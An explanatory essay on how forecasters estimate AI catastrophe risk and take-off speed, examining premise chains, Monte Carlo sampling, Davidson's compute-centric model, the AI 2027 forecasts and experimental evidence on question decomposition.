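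He has also told critics that the dispute is mostly about particular probabilities. He doubts that many people who reject his total would accept his figure for every premise. Comparing figures premise by premise helps show what kind of disagreement it is. Someone who accepts every figure but still expects a much higher risk must have in mind a route to it that the premises don't cover. Someone who thinks the third premise deserves 80% can argue for that figure directly.

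In May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to his probability for each of five premises would produce a change of about that size, and he had already said that his numbers were unstable, so the revision doesn't necessarily mean that the method had misled him.

### Using a range for each step

A single best guess for each step doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist, argues that leaving out this uncertainty matters a great deal when the forecaster multiplies several probabilities.

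Bates asked 42 people how likely each of six steps similar to Carlsmith's was, assuming somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to ask how surprised we should be that we see no alien civilisations.

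The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The results are lopsided because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer sharply reduces the risk and a high answer to another step can't raise it again. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a risk of 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change it.

The headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the runs. Bates calls this the best estimate of the risk but admits that people could dispute whether it gives fair odds for a bet. They should dispute it, because fair odds depend on the ordinary average. Suppose one urn contains 1 red ball in 100 and another contains 49 in 100. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, then draws a ball. The chance of red is 25%, the ordinary average, and anyone who offered bets on red at odds based on the geometric mean, 7%, would lose money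 over time.

If the answers to different steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so replacing each best guess with a range leaves the forecast at about 18.7%. Bates adds that this figure may arise from many cases with little risk and a few with a great deal. This helps in deciding what to study, because learning which kind of case we are in could change the forecast a lot.

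How the errors combine also depends on whether respondents' answers to the steps are correlated. Suppose half of the respondents give 90% for each of two steps and the other half give 10% for each. The average answer to each step is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. But no respondent believes the risk is 25%, since half think it is 81% and the other half think it is 1%, which averages 41%.

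Drawing the answer to each step separately at random produces some pairs that nobody gave, with an optimistic answer for one step and a pessimistic answer for the other. The combined estimate is then 81% a quarter of the time, 1% a quarter of the time and 9% half the time. Keeping each person's answers together makes both extremes more common and raises the average from 25% to 41%. The geometric mean is 9% either way.

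Bates's general point about lopsided results can therefore hold even when parameters are correlated, but correlation can change both the forecast and the share of low-risk cases. Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and suspects that a better statistician could fix this. Carlsmith, who had also tried sampling from ranges, noticed that the method missed some correlations.

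Correlation may explain another of Bates's results. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, while multiplying their average answers to each step gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. If people who gave high answers to one step tended to give high answers to others, the averages would differ in this way even if every person's answers were perfectly consistent. The lower figures from multiplying therefore need not be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, though they look like one.

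### Can small errors grow into large ones?

In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano considers whether slight disagreements about small claims could turn into huge disagreements about large ones. He thinks this is mostly not a danger for "careful probabilistic reasoners". If two of them disagree only slightly, each accepts that the other's view is plausible, which seems to prevent most small disagreements from growing this way.

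Suppose one person gives 51% to a claim and another gives 49%. If both round to yes or no, one will reason from the claim and the other from its opposite, and their forecasts may end up far apart. If they keep the probabilities, they will make nearly the same forecast.

An error in one sub-question also has a limited effect on the forecast. If the root event has probability *p*₁ when a claim is true and *p*₀ when it is false, changing the claim's probability by *d* changes the forecast by *d* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), which is never more than *d*. In the earlier example, a fast take-off has a 60% chance if investors are late and 20% if they aren't, so an error of ten percentage points about the investors moves the forecast by only four points. Errors further down the tree usually have an even smaller effect.

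So Christiano is right about errors that travel up a single branch. But a tree has many branches, and ten errors that each move the forecast by four points can together move it by as much as forty. If one careful person gives 90% to each of five necessary steps and another gives 80%, they differ by only ten points on each step, but their results are 59% and 33%.

The argument is weaker still for very small probabilities. If two people assign probabilities of 1% and 0.1% to a necessary step, they are less than one percentage point apart, but their results differ tenfold. For quantities, the disagreement has no upper limit. Two people who differ by a factor of two on each of four factors can disagree sixteenfold about how long take-off will last. They can avoid being surprised by this if each gives a range wide enough to include the other's answer, which is probably what being careful requires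 here.

Christiano is also discussing disagreement rather than error, and two people who share a mistake may agree closely.

### One long argument or several short ones?

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends cluster thinking as a different way to limit the effect of wrong guesses. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model, takes a best guess for each part, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking considers a decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against each other. A perspective that rests on shaky guesses gets only limited weight, however dramatic its conclusion.

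He worries most that one bad number can ruin a sequence. Robin Hanson gave ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics, and put each at 50% to 80%. At 65% each, the product is 1.3%. If one of them really had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the product would be about 1 in 5 million. Leaving out an unlikely condition would also make the estimate too high.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both used cryonics estimates to warn against long chains, but they worried about opposite errors. Yudkowsky thought Kaufman's chain made success look too unlikely, while Karnofsky thought Hanson's could make it look too likely. A chain can contain both errors, and its length doesn't show which is larger.

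Averaging several estimates of the same quantity has a mathematical advantage over multiplying estimates of its parts. If a forecaster multiplies four independent factors, each typically off by a factor of two, her answer will typically be off by a factor of four. The typical error is only a factor of about 1.4 if she instead takes the geometric mean of four independent estimates of the whole answer, each as uncertain as one of those factors.

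For take-off, her four estimates might come from a numerical model, the history of economic growth, the comparison with chimps, and the views of forecasters she respects. If the errors in the model's four factors all go in the same direction, its estimate may be off by a factor of sixteen. If she gives the model a quarter of the weight, this error changes her combined answer by only a factor of two.

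The advantage shrinks if the estimates share their errors. If four estimates are all too short by a factor of two, the combined answer will be too. The estimates may share an assumption, such as continued growth in chip production, or the forecasters she respects may have learned their views from the same model. Before counting an argument as separate, she should check whether it would still hold if one of the others turned out to be wrong.

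Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but he says it often does so without settling what the person should believe. A forecaster has to say how long take-off will last, whereas a funder may be able to choose a research programme without knowing this.

He accepts that a long chain can deserve a lot of trust. In some engineering problems, people understand the parts so well that one model is enough. He would also give more weight to someone who has studied every part of a model until little is left to learn in the near future. The invented take-off model fails this test because a week of work would hardly reduce the uncertainty about its largest factor.

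Cluster thinking gives a lot of weight to precedent and expert opinion, and it requires stronger evidence for stranger conclusions. That protects people from clever but mistaken arguments, but it also makes them slow to accept a fast take-off even if one is coming, since nothing quite like it has happened before. Karnofsky himself thinks sequence thinking is better at producing new ideas and at making predictions in radically unfamiliar situations.

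He therefore uses chains to explore a subject and usually relies on clusters to choose between options. Similarly, a take-off forecaster can work through the tree in detail and then treat its answer as one estimate among several. The weight she gives that answer should depend on how well she knows the tree's weakest parts, which she will have to judge largely by intuition.

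## Where does intuition enter the numerical models of take-off?

A numerical model of take-off is a tree of sub-questions. The modeller answers each of the lowest sub-questions with a number or a range, and formulas combine these into an answer to the root question. Some of the numbers come from data and others are guesses. The formulas need judgement too, because the modeller has to decide which sub-questions to include and how each answer affects the others.

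### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy makes a good worked example, because he explains where nearly every number came from. He measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice as much of it. For the largest training run at any time,

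effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The model then goes round a loop:

1. People invest in better algorithms, better chips and bigger training runs.
2. These investments raise the effective compute of the largest training run.
3. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks.
4. AI speeds up research on algorithms and chips, and makes the economy grow faster, which leaves more money to invest.

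Step 4 needs a formula for how much automation increases output. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). With unlimited AI workers it could rise further, up to 1/(1 − *x*)*ᵏ*, where *k* depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Davidson's best guess is that *k* is 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8. If *k* were 2, the upper limit would be 4. He had some economic evidence on such bottlenecks but considered it only weakly relevant.

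The inputs with the most data behind them describe how much progress research spending produces. Davidson fitted a growth model to past figures and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced about five doublings in computation per dollar. For algorithms, each doubling of spending had produced about 1.25 doublings in efficiency.

Even these figures involved some judgement. Most measurements suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson assumed two and a half, because he thought progress might be slower on the algorithms needed for human-level AI. He estimated that a less cautious assumption would bring such AI two to five years closer and make take-off faster.

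He set other inputs mostly by judgement:

- **The training requirement.** He assumed that training human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020 would take about 10³⁶ operations. This came mostly from Cotra's earlier model, which compares AI with the human brain.
- **The distance.** He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.
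- **The response of investors.** He assumed that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap. He based some of his guesses about growth after this point on wartime munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War.

His estimate of the distance shows how he turned loosely related facts into a number. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the distance, a factor of 300², or 90,000. He got a smaller figure by comparing brain sizes. Among people, a 10% bigger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which seemed enough.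 An AI model ten times bigger might need a hundred times as much computation to train. He weighed these and a few other comparisons and settled on 10,000.

His estimate of the length of take-off changed as he added detail. A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI gave eight years, and a more careful one gave twelve. Including AI's effect on the speed of research and economic growth cut this to five.

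He then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he had chosen. He threw out most draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, since it plainly couldn't. This simple observation corrected one of his guesses, lowering the median distance from 10,000 to about 2,000. The median take-off lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

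Davidson's own range of four months to twenty years is wider, because after running the model he used his judgement again to adjust the results for things it leaves out, such as a sudden jump in ability or delays in putting AI to work.

When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the result changed most with the training requirement, which he had largely taken from somebody else's model. The distance came second. If human-level AI is easier to train, the distance can't be as large, and companies can cover much of it quickly by using more of the chips that already exist. With a median requirement of 10³¹ operations, the median take-off fell to 1.7 years.

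### What a reviewer questioned

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers thought the report was close to the best anyone could do with this kind of analysis, but expected reality to turn out very differently. The reviewer compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or computers.

The reviewer objected most strongly to the evidence for the distance. Davidson needs to compare the valuable tasks that are easiest for AI with those that are hardest. Knowing how much computation takes an AI from weak to expert at Go doesn't help much, because Go is only one task. Some of the other comparisons give only a minimum, but the reviewer thought Davidson had treated them as best guesses. If one argument shows that the distance is at least a hundredfold and another shows that it is at least ten-thousandfold, it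 makes no sense to average them, because the distance must be at least ten-thousandfold.

The reviewer also objected to the formula for effective compute. Davidson multiplies the quality of algorithms by the amount of computation, so a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. The reviewer pointed to a comparison of two designs for speech models, in which the newer one's advantage grew with the size of the run. Its advantage would grow by another factor of about 150 between the training runs of the time and one of 10³⁶ operations. Three such inventions would together give a factor of several million, larger than the whole distance Davidson was trying to estimate.

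The reviewer also questioned how Davidson handled delays in using new AI. Davidson partly allows for them by shortening the distance. But research can speed up without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, and shortening the distance doesn't capture that.

Some of these objections suggest a faster take-off and others a slower one. The reviewer thought take-off might well be much faster than Davidson's model suggested, because a clever new algorithm could arrive at any time. If no such algorithm arrived and a model like Davidson's was right, the reviewer expected a slower take-off than Davidson did, because Davidson had probably underestimated the distance.

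The reviewer also wanted the model tested, for example by starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. Later developments have provided a partial test. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model predicted human-level AI in about 2040 with Davidson's settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated figures the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. His estimates for both had large errors even though they were among his better-measured inputs. This tests the predicted arrival of human-level AI, but nobody can yet check the length of take-off in the same way.

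### The take-off forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain the numbers behind its take-off. They start by assuming that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and that computing power for training stops growing. A superhuman coder can do the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human programmers, but faster and more cheaply.

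They divide the rest of take-off into three gaps. For each gap, they estimate how long people would need to cross it without help from AI, and how many times faster research goes with that help. A simulation then uses these estimates to calculate the time in calendar years.

| From | To | Time for people alone (80% range) | Speed-up at the start | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI that matches the best human researchers but is faster and cheaper | 15% chance of no time; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 times | 0.3 years |
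| AI that matches the best researchers | AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Vastly better AI researcher | Superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times | 0.16 years |

The speed-up reaches 2,000 times by the end. The median take-off lasts about a year, which puts superintelligence in April 2028, but the 80% range for its arrival runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

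The 19 years come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI companies will have done the equivalent of ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches their average researcher. They also guess that people alone would need another five years to produce AI that matches the best researcher, which would bring the total to 15 years, or 1.5 times as much. They define the next gap as twice as large, so they multiply by 1.5 twice more, which takes the total from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If they had guessed ten years instead of five, the same steps would have given an increase of 60 years.

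They estimated the 25-fold speed-up in three ways. First, they listed the ways AIs doing research would help, such as choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early, guessed a factor for each, and multiplied the factors. They set aside the product, 417, because it "feels too high". They chose 25 because the other two methods, which relied on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24. They found this agreement surprising.

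The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor is based on asking eight of the authors' friends at AI companies and adjusting the answer. With a factor of 1.5 instead, both methods would have given about 15.

Rejecting 417 was probably reasonable, since long products of guesses can easily go wrong. But the authors had used the same kind of list to estimate the speed-up from a superhuman coder, and kept that answer almost unchanged because 5 seemed plausible. In both cases, they used their intuition about the total to decide whether to trust the individual guesses.

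Three professional forecasters gave a median of one year for the second gap in the table, where Kokotajlo and Lifland had 0.3.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

In all of these models, a fast take-off depends heavily on whether progress keeps speeding up or slows down as AI improves AI. Modellers often describe this with *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time the total research done to date doubles.

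Suppose AI does all the research, and research goes twice as fast each time AI's ability doubles. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates until it meets some limit. If *r* is below 1, they get longer.

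Davidson's estimate of *r* for algorithms, 1.25, would make each doubling take 87% as long as the last, while a value of 0.8 would make each take 19% longer. Both values are plausible, since Davidson saw massive uncertainty in the historical data on algorithms and called his estimate of past spending shaky. A modest error in *r* can turn an explosion into a slowdown. The formula also ignores the computing power that experiments need, which could hold research back even if *r* is high.

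In 2025, Davidson and Houlden published a separate estimate of this loop for the research group Forethought. According to the AI Futures Project, they based it mainly on trends in how much less computation AI needs to reach the same performance. They then raised the estimate because AI also gets better at a fixed amount of computation, and made several more adjustments to *r* by hand. They expressed the gains as equivalent to having more researchers working in parallel.

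The AI Futures Project prefers to measure research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It published a new model in December 2025 to replace the ones behind AI 2027. The project's introduction to the model admits that only some of the inputs rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Three inputs largely determine whether improvements in taste alone could keep take-off accelerating:

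- how much more the best researchers learn from each experiment than average ones do
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from the second of these. The team estimated it from how quickly AI had moved from below-average to expert human level on other measures, so they had to assume that taste would improve similarly.

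In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste is improving. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 17 months at the old ratio and 45 months at the new one.

The inputs still allow very different results. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027. The full model also includes growth in computing power, so take-off can be quick even if the doublings don't get shorter. With Lifland's settings, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes less than one year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. Lifland raises these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making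 and the wider economy.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the project published in August 2026, shows that three people working on the same model still disagree about one of its most important inputs, how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale after seeing early results from a test of that taste. His colleague Brendan Halstead put it at 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 3.

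### Does the structure decide the answer?

A common objection to these models is that their structure determines much of the answer before anyone chooses an input. The clearest example is the timelines model for AI 2027, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people.

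The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes, initially doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, 45% that each would take the same time, and 10% that each would take 10% longer.

With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. Leaving aside the model's other adjustments, this takes:

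- 3.1 years if the doublings get shorter
- 6.1 years if they stay the same
- 14 years if they get longer.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The other inputs then hardly matter. Raising the required task length from ten years to 1,200 years delays the superhuman coder by about four months. Assuming that today's AI can handle only 15-second tasks, instead of 15-minute ones, also delays it by only about four months.

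The blogger titotal published a long critique of this timelines model in 2025, and the shape of the curve was one of its main targets. Lifland and Jurkovic had given reasons for expecting shorter doublings. For example, someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be a bigger step. With its later model, the project added the argument that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the curve must shoot up at some point. That is a good reason to expect an eventual bend, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right figure.

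In December 2025, the forecasters added a notice saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They think this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also reported a coding mistake that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, a speed-up that should have been 1.87 came out as 3.06. The mistake had brought the median forecast forward by about nine months.

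By August 2026, the project had partly conceded the point about the curve. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists strong disagreement about the curve's shape, which can lead to vastly different predictions, among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. The project now gives most weight to a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programming.

In a simple version of this method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI doubles programmers' speed today, so the gain above normal speed is 1. Kokotajlo also assumes that this gain doubles every five months, and that AI can automate coding completely once programmers work 20 times as fast as normal. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If full automation required a speed-up of 32 times, it would arrive less than four months later. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, roughly as surveys of Anthropic's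 employees suggested, it would arrive more than six months earlier. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to two researchers who felt that the gain was growing more slowly.

The formula that links faster programming to faster research can matter just as much. METR (2026) shows this with a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, which the AI Futures Project uses in a similar form. If programming becomes *M* times as fast, nothing else speeds up, and researchers spend a share β of their time programming, research becomes *M*^β times as fast. With β = 1/2 and *M* = 8, research becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as fast.

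Suppose instead that every project needs a fixed amount of programming and an equal amount of other work. Programming eight times faster would then cut the total time from 1 to 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.56, so research would go only 1.8 times as fast. The gap between the two formulas widens as AI improves. If programming became 100 times faster, research would be ten times faster under Cobb-Douglas, but with fixed amounts it could never be more than twice as fast. Real research lies in between, because people can change what they do when programming takes less time, perhaps by running more complicated experiments. The measured speed of programming doesn't show which formula to use.

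The AI Futures Project's revisions support the objection. When it replaced the AI 2027 timelines model, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved about five years later with Lifland's settings. Only about one of those years came from new estimates of the old inputs. Another came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from fixing the code, including the computing power that experiments need, and changing how the model represented AI's help with research. The team says these improvements changed their views more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model take-off currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

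A similar change in August 2026 made the model's predicted take-off slower by adding the time companies need to retrain AI before they can benefit from a new algorithm. The authors had not thought of this delay before, and they say there might be more omissions like it.

This is a weakness, but forecasters who use no model share it, because they also rely on beliefs about whether progress speeds up and what holds it back, and they may never notice them. Critics can examine a written formula, and their criticism led the AI Futures Project to fix some of its own. The best protection is probably to run several models with different structures. If their results disagree more than the ranges within each model suggest, those ranges are too narrow.

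### Drawing the whole tree

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) describes an attempt to map all the important sub-questions in one diagram, including some that the numerical models mostly leave out. The map covers comparisons with human evolution, what kind of AI reaches human level first, and whether a large stock of spare computing power will be waiting for it. The answers feed into four outputs:

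- whether there will be an intelligence explosion
- whether AI will jump suddenly in ability without improving itself
- how fast the economy will grow
- whether many projects or only a few will have the most capable AI.

On the map, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky also expects a sudden jump. Hanson expects neither, though he expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. Davidson's model doesn't include a sudden jump, so he adds the possibility by hand at the end, giving a substantial jump a probability of about 6%.

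A more complete tree also has vaguer questions at the ends. Whether AI capabilities will jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs are still needed, and the map's options are "few" (at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs), "intermediate" and "huge number". But the map has no settled definition of a breakthrough or method for estimating how many remain. Davidson's inputs are easier to quantify, partly because he left out questions like this one.

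### Precise numbers and imprecise beliefs

A forecast of April 2028 looks precise even when its range runs past 2100, and people tend to repeat the date and forget the range. A detailed story can have the same effect. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals the scenario's AI ends up with. Any specific guess about those goals would be unlikely to be right.

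Davidson's reviewer wanted him to present his results as what the model gives for certain inputs, rather than as the conclusions of an analysis. That would help, but a range from a simulation can still mislead, because it covers only the uncertainty the modeller thought to include. Halstead deals with this by changing the results directly, using figures that are also guesses but are at least visible to the reader. He limits some simulated take-offs to two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production. He also gives a quarter of them a minimum length of six months, in case of delays nobody has thought of.

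The modellers reasonably respond that they have to weigh dozens of considerations whether or not they write them down, and that a model lets other people see how they did it. Anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it on the project's website and see how the results change. The modellers also believe that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, though they call this only a best guess.

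Agreement between methods can also create false confidence. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting the automation of coding, based on time horizons, the speed of programming and AI companies' revenue, gave him basically the same answer. He took this as some reason for more confidence, but he had chosen inputs for all three. The authors did their best not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

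The forecasts also change a good deal. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November 2026, the AI Futures Project subtitled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on take-off speed than on when coding will be automated. In December 2025, the model gave a later date for automated coding than felt right to him. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's answer, but he still gave some weight to his own sense of where things were heading because it had served him well over the previous decade.

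## Does breaking a question down make forecasts more accurate?

Everyone who builds a numerical model of take-off assumes that it helps to answer parts of the question separately and combine the results. Nobody can check this for take-off itself, but researchers can check it on questions with known answers by asking some people for the parts and others to judge the whole question at once (a holistic judgement). Answering in parts, or decomposition, has improved answers to some kinds of question and worsened answers to others.

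### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) reported an early test of decomposition in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They randomly divided 151 people into two roughly equal groups. One group estimated unknown quantities directly, while the other answered smaller questions about the parts of each quantity. Decomposition gave better estimates, especially when people knew little about the problem. The results also suggested that people should supply the numbers and leave the calculation to a computer.

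It's easy to see why this might work. Suppose someone wants to know how many tyres Americans buy each year. Most people have no feel for the total and could easily be wrong by a factor of 30. But they may know that the country has about 340 million people. They could then guess that there are 0.8 vehicles per person, with four tyres each, and that drivers replace their tyres every four years. This gives

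340 million × 0.8 × 4 ÷ 4 = 272 million.

Three of these numbers are uncertain. If each is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result will typically be off by a factor of about 3.3, which is much better than 30. But someone who works for a tyre company and can guess the total to within 20% would do worse by multiplying these three estimates.

Later experiments fit this reasoning. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected decomposition to help only when the answer was extreme, such as a very large number, and people were very unsure of it. They first re-examined two published studies, in which decomposition had improved accuracy on the nine problems that met both conditions but not on the other six.

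MacGregor and Armstrong then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Again, decomposition helped when the quantity was extreme and uncertain. On other problems, it often made the estimates less accurate.

Few studies have tested whether decomposition makes forecasts more accurate. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, covered 25 years of research on forecasting by judgement. It found only a few cases in which researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with holistic ones from a control group. According to the review, many people who proposed new ways to decompose forecasts relied on "an act of faith" that decomposition would help, or valued it because it leaves a record that others can inspect.

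The exceptions mostly concerned time series, such as monthly sales figures. In a 1990 study by Edmundson, people forecast more accurately when they estimated the long-run trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson later found that when several special events had disturbed a series at the same time, forecasters did better if they estimated each event's effect separately rather than the combined effect.

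The reviewers also repeated a warning from Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy. This may happen if the parts are more complicated or less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people.

### Judging probabilities

Dividing an event into parts can change the probability people give it even if they learn nothing new. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in the last branch.

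The researchers then removed three branches that had accounted for another 39%. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but people who saw the shorter diagram gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the pair a larger share than they had given the single branch.

Tversky and Koehler found a similar effect in 1994 when they asked Stanford students about causes of death. On average, students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, murder and other unnatural causes separately.

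More than nine in ten deaths in the United States are from natural causes, so listing the parts moved the first answer towards the truth and the second further away. Listing the parts raises the total whether or not it was too low, probably because a list reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked and makes each one more vivid.

The two totals from the lists add up to an impossible 126%. Scaling them down to add up to 100% gives natural causes 58%, the same as students said without a list. This removes the effect of listing, but it doesn't correct for what the students don't know about how people die.

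This effect can make an abrupt take-off look too likely to a forecaster who lists many routes to it, and too unlikely to one who lists many obstacles, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can reduce the effect by listing both in similar detail. A small probability for "something else" may also be too low, since the mechanics underestimated that category even for cars.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) tested whether decomposition helps people say how uncertain they are. They asked for ranges of possible values for unknown quantities, as take-off modellers do, and compared direct answers with ones calculated from parts. Decomposition made the answers neither more accurate nor better calibrated. (Someone is well calibrated if, for example, the truth falls inside her 90% ranges about 90% of the time.)

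This is what we'd expect if people are overconfident about the parts too. If a forecaster multiplies four independent guesses and thinks each is typically off by a factor of 1.5, when each is really off by a factor of two, they will expect the product to be off by a factor of 2.25, when it is typically off by a factor of four.

### Forecasting what people will do

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested decomposition on real events. In April 2019, they brought 96 people into a laboratory in Spain and asked how likely three things were in the next 30 days:

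- Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election.
- The head of Coca-Cola would announce a drink containing marijuana.
- The tennis player Rafael Nadal would take part in a hard-court competition.

Participants first gave a direct forecast. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and the person's actual chance of success. Finally, they answered the original question again. Their pay depended partly on how accurate their forecasts were.

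The two middle answers don't determine a forecast by themselves, so the researchers tried four rules for combining them. Suppose a participant thinks May would need at least a 40% chance of winning to call an election, and that her real chance is 60%. The rules give quite different forecasts:

| Rule | Forecast that May calls an election | Accuracy compared with direct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| She acts whenever her chance is higher than she needs | 100% | Worse |
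| Her chance divided by the sum of the two numbers: 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) | 60% | Better |
| The same, with exponentials: *e*^0.6/(*e*^0.6 + *e*^0.4) | 55% | Better |
| Allow for the participant's uncertainty about both numbers | Between 50% and 100%, and closer to 50% the less the participant knows about the subject | Better |

Under textbook decision theory, the first rule is the right choice if the participant has both numbers exactly right. It did worse than direct forecasts because it makes no allowance for error, so its forecasts get the best possible score when right and the worst possible score when wrong.

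The other three rules pull forecasts towards 50%. The one with exponentials always gives a forecast between 27% and 73%. Moving towards 50% helps overconfident people. Someone who always says 90% and is right half the time has an average Brier score of 0.41, and would get 0.26 by saying 60%. Gomez and colleagues noticed that their rules helped the weaker forecasters and harmed the best ones. For people who said they knew little about a subject, the improvement came from moving their forecasts closer to 50%.

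Some of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with the sub-questions. The researchers could have tested this by moving the direct forecasts a similar amount towards 50% and comparing the scores. The combined forecasts weren't very good either, since under every rule about half of them scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

Thinking about the parts had much less effect than combining them with a formula. When participants answered the original question again, 69% kept their first forecast, even though their answers about the parts often supported the opposite one. In about 30% of cases, participants called an action likely but estimated that its chance of success was too low, or called it unlikely but estimated that the chance was high enough. Nearly two-thirds of participants did this at least once.

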